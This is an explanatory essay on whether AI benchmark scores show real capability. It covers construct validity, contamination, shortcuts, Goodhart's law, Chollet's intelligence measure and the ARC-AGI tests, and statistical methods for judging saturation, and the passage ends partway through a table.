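# Benchmark saturation and whether passing a test shows the underlying capability

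## What a benchmark score is meant to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers, journalists and regulators read them as evidence of what the model can do. The score is a tally of right answers on one set of questions, but readers usually care about a capability, the general ability behind the answers, such as mathematical reasoning or programming. Inferring the capability from the score takes several steps, any of which can fail without changing the score.

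### How a benchmark works

Modern benchmarking goes back to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, wanted to know whether the AI projects it funded were making progress. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), DARPA set a concrete problem, provided public data for building systems, and scored the systems on data their builders had not seen. The paper lists four parts of such a benchmark: the problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, a well-known early example, the problem is to identify the handwritten digit in a small greyscale image, and the metric is the share of digits identified correctly. Current methods reach about 99.87%.

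A test of large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) usually has no training portion, because the model is already trained. The benchmark is a list of questions with an answer key. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) break such a test into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the key.

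A benchmark score also depends on how evaluators run the test. MMLU is a four-option multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. Guessing earns 25%, so a score of 40% is only a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score. In the classic procedure, which TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* describes, software computes the probability the model assigns to each of the letters A, B, C and D after the question, and marks the item correct if the right letter has the highest probability. Other evaluators let the model write its answer and read the letter from that. Many evaluators used to put worked examples before the question, but this practice had largely died out by early 2025, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 12*. Two published MMLU scores may therefore come from quite different procedures.

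A score also depends on chance. If a system would answer a proportion p of all such questions correctly, its score on n independent questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 95% on 100 questions, that is about 2.2 percentage points, which gives a margin of roughly four points either way, so a system that scores 93% could easily be just as good.

### From "scored 95%" to "can reason"

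Suppose a teacher wants to know whether three pupils can add two-digit numbers. The teacher tests them on 100 of the 8,100 possible sums, with four possible answers for each. Ana is the only one who has learned to add two-digit numbers, but she makes three slips and gets the lowest score, 97. Ben got hold of the test beforehand, memorised the answers and scores 100. Cleo has noticed that the wrong options always end in the wrong digit, so she adds only the units column and also scores 100.

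Linguists and psychologists distinguish performance from competence. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, credits the distinction to Noam Chomsky and defines competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does. For a benchmark, performance is the score, and competence is the underlying ability that people take the score to show. Some benchmark papers claim to measure only performance. For example, *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) states that its scores do not reflect competence. Kearns (2026) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that researchers more often report a result as if it were the capability.

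Freiesleben and Zezulka write the inference from a benchmark score as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports a conclusion I only together with assumptions A. More ambitious conclusions need more assumptions.

The most modest conclusion to draw from a benchmark score is that the system would do equally well on further questions of the same kind. This follows only if the test questions are independent of the system, are a fair random sample of their kind, and are numerous enough. Ben's test fails the first condition. On a fresh sheet from the same 8,100 sums, he would recognise about one, guess the rest, and score around 26. The equivalent problem in a language model is contamination, which means that its training data contains test questions, answers or close copies.

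Cleo would also pass the fresh sheet and every later sheet this teacher writes, but she fails when she has to write out the answer herself. Her trick is a shortcut, meaning a rule that gives right answers on the test without the ability the test was meant to require. Inferring the ability from success on similar questions therefore takes evidence from differently built tests and an argument that the task involves the ability. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) states that a high score supports a capability claim only if success required that capability.

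Scoring rules can also make this step fail. In ImageNet, the test that dominated computer vision in the 2010s, systems had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if any of its five guesses matched the official label. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a system could be shown a miniature schnauzer, guess miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan, and get full marks.

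The last step is to infer from a system's ability that it will work well in practice. Ana can add, but a cashier also has to read prices, give change and keep a queue moving. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) gives the example of a model that gains a reputation for doctor-level expertise by scoring well on multiple-choice medical exams, although passing exams is a small part of a doctor's work. A decision to deploy a system also depends on things that accuracy doesn't measure, such as how much harm its errors would cause and to whom.

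Broader claims need more evidence. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, give the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That result is decent evidence that the system can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. They add that a test too narrow to support the second claim may still be perfectly good for the first. Claims also tend to become broader as people repeat them. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) describes this happening with SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can resolve reported issues in existing software. Through a series of small, understandable generalisations, a result about fixing issues becomes a claim of general superiority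 at coding.

### Construct validity and the Oxford review

Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists, since nobody can observe intelligence or a personality trait directly. They call such an attribute a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to. Ben's and Cleo's marks have almost no construct validity as measures of their ability to add.

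Bean and colleagues, a team led from Oxford, checked how well the makers of language-model benchmarks attend to construct validity. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly covering 2018 to 2024, narrowed them with a keyword search and an automated screen, and had 29 expert reviewers read those that remained. Of the 445 benchmarks in the review, 78.2% came with a definition of what they measured. The reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested, which leaves only about 41% of the benchmarks with a widely agreed definition. Of all 445, 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

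The exact figures are less reliable than the overall pattern. Two reviewers separately coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also excludes tests that companies release outside conferences. A test can still be valid when the argument for its validity is missing. When the team examined GSM8K in detail, they found it a generally valid test of grade-school maths, though contamination had probably raised scores over time. They were more hesitant to treat it as a test of "logical reasoning".

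### Saturation and Goodhart's law

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer reliably separates the best systems. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), who built an index to measure saturation in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, require that the top models' scores be statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level observed on the test. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation, because a new kind of model may still pull ahead.

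Being saturated and being broken are separate faults in a benchmark. If a whole class scores 100 on the addition sheet, perhaps everyone has learned to add. The sheet can no longer rank the class, but it has done its job. Akhtar and colleagues likewise say that if a benchmark was valid, saturation can mean that the task is solved. If half the class has seen the answers, the marks will spread out but rank the pupils by who saw them, so the test has failed without being saturated. The average score does not separate these cases. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, show average accuracy on MMLU climbing over time and note that, without results for individual questions, it is impossible to tell how much of the climb is real improvement and how much is contamination.

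One reason a valid test may stop being valid is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. If a school pays its teachers by results on the addition sheet, lessons will drift towards those 100 sums even if nobody cheats. Bean and colleagues describe the same drift in AI, where years of work on a popular benchmark favour techniques that happen to suit it, even when every developer acts in good faith. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) likens the result to exam-driven schooling, in which a mark reflects both general ability and skill at the exam.

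The damage from tuning models to a test varies. In 2019, researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test with new photographs gathered in the original way, and models did about 11% to 14% worse on it. A drop is consistent with Goodhart's law, but this one was smaller for newer and better models, the opposite of what years of tuning to the old photographs should produce. The researchers attributed it to slight differences in how they had collected the images. The order of the models also hardly changed. A benchmark can therefore rank systems fairly well without accurately showing how good they are. Paul (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, says a headline like "95% on Benchmark X" conflates a system's rank with its ability.

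### Valid for whom?

Schmon (2026) argues in *Measuring the Ruler* that validity is a property of a test paired with a system, not of the test alone. A benchmark supports a claim about a system's reasoning only once someone has validated it for that system, and the same benchmark may support different conclusions about systems trained differently towards different goals. On this view, saturation is evidence about the pairing, and writing a harder test may not address the problem. Schmon applies the argument to MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval (a set of short programming problems), and proposes that benchmark papers briefly state the assumptions behind treating a test validated for one system as valid for another.

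Exams for people rely on facts about people that examiners rarely need to write down, such as that no candidate has read most of the public internet, which a language model may well have done. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore warn against simply giving language models tests designed for humans. Bean and colleagues give a smaller example. The AIME, an American school mathematics contest, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. That is sensible for teenagers, but a model's score on the contest doesn't show how well it handles awkward numbers.

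Some experimental evidence suggests that a system's history matters. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) gave 61 models the same extra training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. Model rankings agreed well across benchmarks after this training, but poorly without it. Uneven preparation would explain the difference, though consistent rankings could still reflect something other than the named ability. Taken strictly, Schmon's position would also require fresh validation for every new model, which few evaluators could manage. A more workable approach is to ask how the new model differs from the systems for which the test was known to work.

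### Is there anything behind the performance?

One may object that it is pointless to ask about underlying competence, because nobody observes an ability directly, in a child or in a machine. We say that a child can add because she gets sums right, so it seems arbitrary not to say the same of a model that keeps getting sums right.

Much of this is correct. The difference between Ana and Ben matters because it affects how each will do on the next sheet, and a claim about competence that made no difference to any further test would be hard to take seriously. Firestone concedes that the theoretical status of the distinction is under debate and defends it by its usefulness. In two cases, a better test settled whether a failure reflected a lack of ability. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. Psychologists suspected poor motor control, so they showed babies puppet shows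 that required no movement, and the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support. With chimpanzees the result went the other way. They do not learn to speak, perhaps because of their vocal tracts, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. Nim picked up some words but never mastered the grammar.

Kearns argues that many flawed benchmarks together can estimate an ability better than any one of them. Combining benchmarks reduces errors that differ from test to test, but not errors the tests share. Kearns also finds that standard statistical methods, applied to a large collection of scores, tend to extract something close to model size.

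People still disagree about what evidence would be enough to show that a system has a capability. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) argues that a benchmark fails if a system can pass it without the right internal mechanism, whereas someone who equates ability with performance would ask only for more and wider tests. But the paper also says that real adaptive ability and an imitation of it look identical under a benchmark's conditions and can be told apart only outside them. Both sides therefore need tests beyond the benchmark, and they need to agree on what they are testing for, which is hard. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), specialists showed almost no consensus on what "reasoning" means when applied to AI.

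Checking a high score therefore starts with the name of the ability and works outwards:

1. Name the capability and say what would count as lacking it, as François Chollet did for the ARC-AGI puzzle tests.
2. Find out whether the benchmark is saturated, since small gaps between top systems may be noise.
3. Look for contamination. It matters here whether the tasks are public, semi-private (withheld, but shown to outside models during testing) or private (run only offline).
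4. Look for shortcuts, for instance by asking a model to state the rule it used, as researchers have done with the ConceptARC puzzles.
5. Count the test-time compute, the computation a system spends while answering, as distinct from the computation spent on training it.
6. Limit what the solver may spend, in money, time or moves, and see how much of the score survives.
7. Separate the model from its harness, the software that feeds it the task, keeps its memory and passes on its actions.
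8. Test the same skill outside the benchmark, on tasks that call for the same ability in a different form.

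## Naming the capability a test claims to measure

The first check on a high score is whether people are claiming more for it than the task can support. This means naming the ability the score is meant to show, then asking whether a system could do the task without that ability. AI researchers learned this from chess, which many of them once treated as a test of thinking in general.

### Chess and Deep Blue

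Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, among the founders of AI research, wrote in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958) that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour.

This expectation was reasonable at the time. No program could play well by examining every possible game, since there are about 10¹²⁰ of them. Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, credits that figure to the mathematician Claude Shannon. According to the Computer History Museum, researchers saw very early that their computers were too slow for brute force. Newell and Simon proposed heuristics instead, the rules of thumb that people use to solve problems. With Shaw, they wrote a program meant to imitate how human masters play. If a strong program had to choose its moves roughly as people do, building one would teach researchers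 a good deal about how people think.

In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, mainly by searching. For each possible move, it searched through the opponent's replies, its own answers, and so on for many moves ahead. It scored the position at the end of each sequence with a formula that engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. It then worked backwards from those scores, assuming that each player would always pick their best move. This procedure is called minimax, and Shannon was among the first to use it in a chess program. Special-purpose chips let Deep Blue examine up to about 200 million positions a second.

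Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, contrasts this result with a list Newell made in 1973 of the abilities chess involves, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. People use these abilities to play chess, but Deep Blue won without most of them. Neither the program nor the knowledge of how to build it carried over to anything but similar board games. In the notation of the previous section, the inference from the measurement M (winning at chess) to the conclusion I (general reasoning) depended on the assumption A that only a general reasoner could win, and A was false. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, similarly said that chess programs reach grandmaster level by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding" (quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*).

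### Skill and intelligence

Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues that people who take a computer's chess victory as evidence of general intelligence confuse intelligence with skill. Skill is how well a system does a particular task, while intelligence is how efficiently it acquires new skills. In people the two usually go together. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can learn many other things. The inference from skill to intelligence doesn't hold for a machine that got its skill in some other way.

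As Chollet notes, developers can give a system skill at a task by building in knowledge. Suppose an engineer works out the answer to an IQ test puzzle and writes a program that produces it. The program's success shows that the engineer is intelligent, and nobody would expect the program to solve a different puzzle.

Developers can also increase a system's skill by adding training data. Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores past situations, each paired with a good response. Given a new situation, the table finds the most similar stored one and repeats its response. Developers can generate unlimited situations from a video game, so a large enough table could play any one game well, but it would be useless at a different game. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, beat top players after 45,000 years' worth of practice. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who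 were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Chollet argues that a program can master a task without being intelligent, because the intelligence was in the researchers who wrote it. On this view, no fixed task demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to learn a wide range of new tasks. This is his reply to the complaint that critics move the goalposts by deciding, whenever a machine masters a task, that the task never needed intelligence. The complaint is still partly fair to make against critics who lower their opinion of a test only after a machine passes it. Critics can avoid this by stating in advance what a pass would show.

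### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks. The definition takes into account the knowledge it started with (priors), what it learned from practice (experience), and how far the test differs from the practice (generalisation difficulty).

He measures them using algorithmic complexity. The algorithmic complexity of a string of symbols s, written H(s), is the length of the shortest program that outputs s. H(s | r) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s when given r, so it is small if r already contains most of s.

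Take some task, and let Sol be the shortest program that does it well enough to count as solving it. Let S₀ be the system before any practice, and Sₜ the system at step t of its practice. Chollet then expresses each quantity as a share of H(Sol):

- Priors: P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | S₀)] / H(Sol). This is the share of the solution that the system contained from the start.
- Experience: E = Σₜ [H(Sol | Sₜ) − H(Sol | Sₜ, dataₜ)] / H(Sol). At each step, this adds the information about the solution that the new data offers and the system does not yet have. A learner that needs to see something ten times accrues that experience ten times.
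- Generalisation difficulty: GD = H(Sol | Train, S₀) / H(Sol), where Train is the shortest program that gets the practice material exactly right. This is the share of the solution that remains to be found, given Train and the original system. (Chollet's wording describes it as the share that training explains, but his formula gives the share left unexplained.)

The intelligence of the system over a range of tasks T is then

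I = average over T of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)]

Here θ is the skill level that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value the evaluator places on solving it. The sum runs over every course of practice C that leads the system to a solution, and p(C) is the probability of that course. A system that solves the task only some of the time therefore gets less credit.

Suppose two systems end up with the same score on a task whose shortest solution is 100 bits long. Both contain 20 of those bits at the start, so P = 0.2. Both practise on the same four examples, each offering another 20 bits. The shortest program that fits the examples leaves out some of this information, because it only has to get those four right. Suppose that program and the original system together still lack half the solution, so GD = 0.5.

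The quick learner learns each example the first time it sees it. Its experience is 4 × 20 = 80 bits, so E = 0.8, and its ratio is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. The slow learner retains nothing until its sixth time through the examples. Its experience is 6 × 80 = 480 bits, so E = 4.8, and its ratio is 0.5 / (0.2 + 4.8) = 0.1. The two learners would get the same benchmark score, but on Chollet's measure the quick learner is five times as intelligent on this task.

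A developer copies the whole solution into a third system, so P = 1. The system gets the same score with no practice, so E = 0. Nothing is left to find, so GD = 0 and the ratio is also 0.

The numbers in this example have to be invented because, by a standard result in the theory of computation, no procedure can calculate H for every string. Chollet also says that quantifying prior knowledge in full would generally be impractical, and he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. In practice, the formula is most useful as a list of what a raw score leaves out. Chollet presents it as one useful definition among several. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, likes the definition and agrees that efficiency at acquiring skills is one manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to it.

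The value ω is also a choice. Chollet sets it to favour tasks that matter to people, and holds that human intelligence is general only relative to such tasks. For instance, people are bad at multiplying ten-digit numbers, and they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest, rather than the shortest, route through a set of points.

### The grid puzzles

Since Chollet could not measure priors and experience, he designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, to try to hold them fixed. It contains 1,000 tasks. In each task, the solver sees usually about three pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a test grid and must draw its partner from scratch, getting the height, width and every cell right.

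Odouard and Mitchell (2022), in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, describe a task whose rule is roughly "extract the color of the topmost stripe". In an invented version of this task, the first pair's input has a red stripe one cell thick above a blue stripe two cells thick, and the output is a single red cell. The rule could be "always answer red", "take the thinnest stripe" or "take the top stripe". The second input has a green stripe one cell thick above a red stripe three cells thick, and the output is green, which rules out "always answer red". The third has a yellow stripe two cells thick above a green stripe one cell thick, and the output is yellow, which rules out "take the thinnest stripe". The test grid has a thick blue stripe above two thinner stripes, so the answer is a single blue cell.

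A more complicated rule would also fit these three pairs, as it would any finite set of examples. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* that the tasks therefore assume a preference for simple rules. Solvers also get more than one attempt at each test grid. Chollet originally allowed three, to cover ambiguous tasks and mistakes in filling in the cells, and the current rules allow two. Without the third pair in the example, a solver could use one attempt on the thinnest stripe and the other on the top one.

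The small number of examples limits how much experience each task provides. To stop developers from preparing for particular tasks, Chollet gave each task its own rule, wrote the tasks by hand, and withheld 200 of them. Evaluators now reserve the private set for contest entries and use the semi-private set for commercial models, because testing a commercial model requires sending the tasks to the company's computers, where they could leak.

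### Core knowledge

Any test presupposes some knowledge. The stripe task presupposes that the solver sees a row of red cells as one thing and understands what "top" means. Chollet wanted people and machines to start level, so he turned to core knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology about the assumptions that humans are born with. He lists four groups:

- Objects hold together, persist over time and affect each other only by contact.
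- Some objects are agents, which have goals and pursue them efficiently.
- Small quantities can be compared, sorted, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

The tasks avoid anything that people have to learn, such as language, the meaning of an arrow or what a cat looks like.

Critics can fairly call this list a choice, since psychologists have not settled on one. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) notes that the main statement of the theory describes four systems and considers a fifth, and that later work extends the number to six. The test's own list has also changed. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the newest version, lists gravity, momentum and bouncing, and leaves out counting. Chollet called this knowledge innate in 2019, but *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) says that children acquire it early, typically before the age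 of four. Even an agreed list would leave room for argument about its contents. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) calls the knowledge the puzzles require "enormously open-ended", since even deciding what counts as an object can depend on context.

Disagreement over the list of priors matters little when comparing two similar models on the puzzles, but it matters more for the claim that the test compares people and machines fairly. In 2019 Chollet wrote that evaluators should not use such a test on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. Language models, whose scores now get most of the attention, have been trained on a large part of the internet. Most of that material is irrelevant to coloured grids, and Chollet's formula would hardly count it against them. Material resembling the puzzles would count, but the list of priors does not show whether models have been trained on any.

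### From puzzles to games

Chollet's own test, ARC, had the same problem as chess at its first public contest in 2020. The best entry solved only 20% of the private tasks, but Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that the entries together solved 49%, mostly by brute-force search through possible programs. Nearly half the tasks might therefore be solvable with little of the reasoning Chollet had in mind.

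ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but uses tasks that are harder to solve this way. Many combine several rules. In one, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes, and fit each into its matching hole. In others, each step depends on the result of the last, or a feature of the grid determines how the rule applies.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The solver sees a grid and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It is told that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning. It has to experiment, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The easy first level serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The score depends on how many moves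 the solver needs compared with people.

The change of format addresses a weakness that Chollet identified in 2019, when he wrote that real problem-solving often involves forming a hypothesis and testing it, which a fixed set of examples hardly allows. The designers also used program length, the idea behind his formula, to compare games. If a single program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, they judged that the games were probably too alike.

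| | ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | ARC-AGI-3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Infer a rule from pairs of grids | Same, with more complex rules | Learn and win an unexplained game |
| Largest grid | 30 × 30, 10 colours | 30 × 30, 10 colours | 64 × 64, 16 colours |
| Semi-private set | 100 tasks | 120 tasks | 55 games |
| Private set | 100 tasks | 120 tasks | 55 games |
| Human check | At least one of three people solved each task | At least two people solved each task, out of two to ten who tried | At least two of ten people solved each game |

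The claim that humans can solve 100% of the tasks often appears beside AI scores on these tests. As the last row shows, it means that a few people solved each task, not that a typical person would solve them all. In the ARC-AGI-2 trials, people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted.

### One more narrow skill?

The most serious objection to Chollet's puzzles is that, like chess, they may test a narrow skill rather than general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition of general intelligence tied so closely to one class of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that class. According to *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), each puzzle has a single correct answer, which the solver reaches by finding the simplest combination of a given set of operations. Few problems outside the test have this structure.

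*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes how a developer could exploit this. The developer could generate huge numbers of possible grid patterns and pay people to label the ones that fit core knowledge. A system built on those labels might score well, but its score would depend on the labellers' intelligence, just as the scores of IQ-puzzle programs depend on the intelligence of their engineers.

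There is some evidence that the structure is simple enough for this to be a worry. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator that assembles puzzles from three parts: a layout for the grid, a selector that picks out certain objects, and an action that changes them. The generator can produce thousands of new tasks and can express every task in ConceptARC, an earlier collection of ARC-style puzzles. Those puzzles are deliberately easy, so this doesn't show that the same method would cover ARC-AGI-2, let alone the games.

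Success also did not always carry over from one grid puzzle to another. Odouard and Mitchell tested the program that came second in the 2020 contest, which had solved the stripe task, on 14 new tasks about top and bottom. It solved 29% of them. It had also solved a task about moving objects to a boundary, but it solved only 8% of 12 variations on that idea. The samples are small and the program is old, and Odouard and Mitchell offer the results as an illustration of the method. But the results show that the claim "this system understands 'top'" can be too broad even when every test item is a grid puzzle.

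The puzzles did, however, detect something that other tests missed. Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000, yet the best ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed around 34%. Scores rose sharply only when systems began to adapt to each task while answering, most visibly with OpenAI's o3 in late 2024. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the test thereby identified a new ability, which coding tools have since used widely. This is better evidence than chess provided, because the change in scores coincided with a change in what AI could do elsewhere. But it is a single episode, interpreted by the test's own designers. Chollet's 2019 paper says that establishing the test's validity would take large statistical studies of how well scores predict performance on other things, and lists the lack of them as a weakness.

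### What the ARC Prize Foundation claims

In 2019 Chollet suggested that a machine that solved his puzzles as well as people do could learn from a handful of demonstrations to do a wide range of tasks that normally require human intelligence. He called this highly speculative and said it might prove as wrong as Newell's hopes for chess.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which now runs the tests, claims less. It counts a system as artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it can learn every skill that people can, just as efficiently. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a post about a model that came close to full marks in one test set-up, says that the model can efficiently work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves and reach goals in it without specific instructions. But the post also says that saturating the benchmark is not "proof of achieving AGI",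 and that the foundation made this clear when it launched the test. The real world is more complex and open-ended than the games, which have a narrow format and fixed goals, and in which the same action in the same state always has the same effect.

Chollet's December 2024 criterion for AGI is that people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. By this standard, failing a task that most people find easy is evidence that a system is not AGI, but a full score on a single benchmark cannot show that it is. The criterion also depends on how hard people look for such tasks, and designers might find none simply because they have run out of ideas.

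## Deciding whether a benchmark is saturated

A benchmark can target a clearly named ability and still be useless for comparing the best systems if their scores are too close together. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, decided this had happened to GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and stopped running it on new models. In its archived table, *GPQA Diamond* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is first with 95.45%, GPT-5.6 Sol second with 95.20% and Gemini 3.7 Flash fifth with 93.94%. Whether this order reflects real differences between the models depends on how much of each score is luck and on how high a perfect system could score.

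### Sampling error

By the standard-error formula given earlier, √(p(1 − p)/n), a score of 94% on 198 questions has a standard error of √(0.94 × 0.06/198), or about 1.7 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of √(1.7² + 1.7²), or about 2.4 points, because chance affects both. By the usual convention, a gap is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors, which here is about 4.7 points. The models in first and fifth place are 1.5 points apart. Repeating the calculation down the Vals AI table shows that the leader is not significantly ahead of any model above 25th place. The top 24 models may well differ in ability, but 198 questions are too few to show it. A gap between 94% and 95% would be significant only on a test with about 4,000 questions.

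This calculation treats the two models as if they had answered different questions, but they answered the same ones, and a question that both get right, or both get wrong, gives no information about which is better. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends comparing models question by question. Suppose model A misses 12 of the 198 questions and model B misses 20, a gap of 4.0 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the difference has a standard error of 2.7 points, so the gap is not significant. But if B also missed 10 of the 12 questions that A missed, the models differ on only 12 questions, of which A alone got 10 right and B alone got 2. The standard error falls to √(12 − 8²/198)/198, or 1.7 points, and the same gap is significant. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing, together with averaging over repeated answers, can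 detect differences several times smaller. Pairing requires each model's result on every question, which leaderboards that publish only averages do not provide.

The simple formula understates the uncertainty because it leaves out other sources of error. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get a different score when it answers the same questions again. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluations, notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Some evaluators ask each question several times and treat every answer as if it came from a new question. The correct standard error can then be more than three times the one they report. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard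 errors 40 to 60% too small.

### Wrong answer keys

A perfect solver would not score 100% on a test with mistakes in its answer key. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.49% of the whole test is faulty. Some questions have the wrong official answer, and others have no right option or more than one. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. Some chemistry questions have part of the question as option A and are missing the real option D.

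If a proportion e of the questions are faulty, and a perfect solver matches the official answer on a proportion g of those, its score will be

ceiling = 1 − e(1 − g)

For MMLU, e is about 0.065. If the perfect solver never matches a faulty key, the ceiling is 93.5%. If it matches one time in four, as a random guesser would, the ceiling is 95.1%. The true ceiling may be a little higher, since some of the questions counted in e are badly worded but have a sensible official answer.

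The worst subject was virology, where 57 of the 100 questions had faults. Ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on all 100 questions, and between 86% and 93% on the 43 without faults. That difference is far too large for chance to explain. The change in ranking, which Gema and colleagues also stress, is weaker evidence. One version of Llama 3.1 rose from 16th to first, but a score of 91% on 43 questions has a standard error of over four points, so the new ranking is mostly noise too.

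Wrong answer keys may distort scores more than rankings, because every model faces the same bad questions. For example, the research organisation Epoch AI audited FrontierMath, the collection of very hard mathematics problems it maintains, and corrected errors in 42% of the problems in the main tiers. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, scores rose and the rankings stayed broadly the same.

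Models can also score above the apparent ceiling. LabIndex, a site that catalogues benchmarks, reports an estimate by Epoch AI that about 8% of GPQA Diamond's questions may be invalid, which would put the ceiling between 92% and 94%. The leading models score higher than that, and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. Perhaps fewer questions are faulty than Epoch AI estimated. Otherwise the models are giving wrong answers that match the key, either because they make the same mistakes as the question writers or because they have seen the key. On MMLU's law and formal logic questions, Gema and colleagues found that some models did at least as well on the faulty items as on the others, and took this as possible evidence of memorisation. A score above the ceiling is therefore a good reason to check for contamination.

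### The saturation index

Developers often use "saturated" for a test on which a single model gets close to full marks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of that model, says it "saturates" the hardest tier of FrontierMath with 98%. This is a claim about one system, and several others might still be far behind and easy to tell apart. Akhtar and colleagues instead measure whether the top five models have bunched together. If s₁ is the best score, s₅ the fifth best and n the number of questions, their index S comes from three steps:

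- SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n), an estimate of the uncertainty in the gap between the two scores.
- R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, the gap measured in units of that uncertainty.
- S = exp(−R²), which is 1 if the models tie and approaches 0 as they spread out.

They call an index of 0.7 or more high saturation, and 0.9 or more very high.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the first model scored 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%. The square root of 500 is 22.4, so SE = √([0.992 × 0.008 + 0.982 × 0.018] / 22.4) = 0.034. The gap between the two scores is 0.010, so R = 0.010/0.034 = 0.30 and S = exp(−0.30²), or about 0.92.

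The formula uses √n where the usual standard error has n, so it treats a test of 500 questions as if it had about 22. Akhtar and colleagues explain that their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and that the largest would otherwise rarely count as saturated. They are right that ordinary standard errors are too small. But for 500 questions the substitution makes the standard error 4.7 times as large, which is more than the threefold correction above. The last column of this table repeats the calculation with n in place of √n.

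| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Index with √n | Index with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
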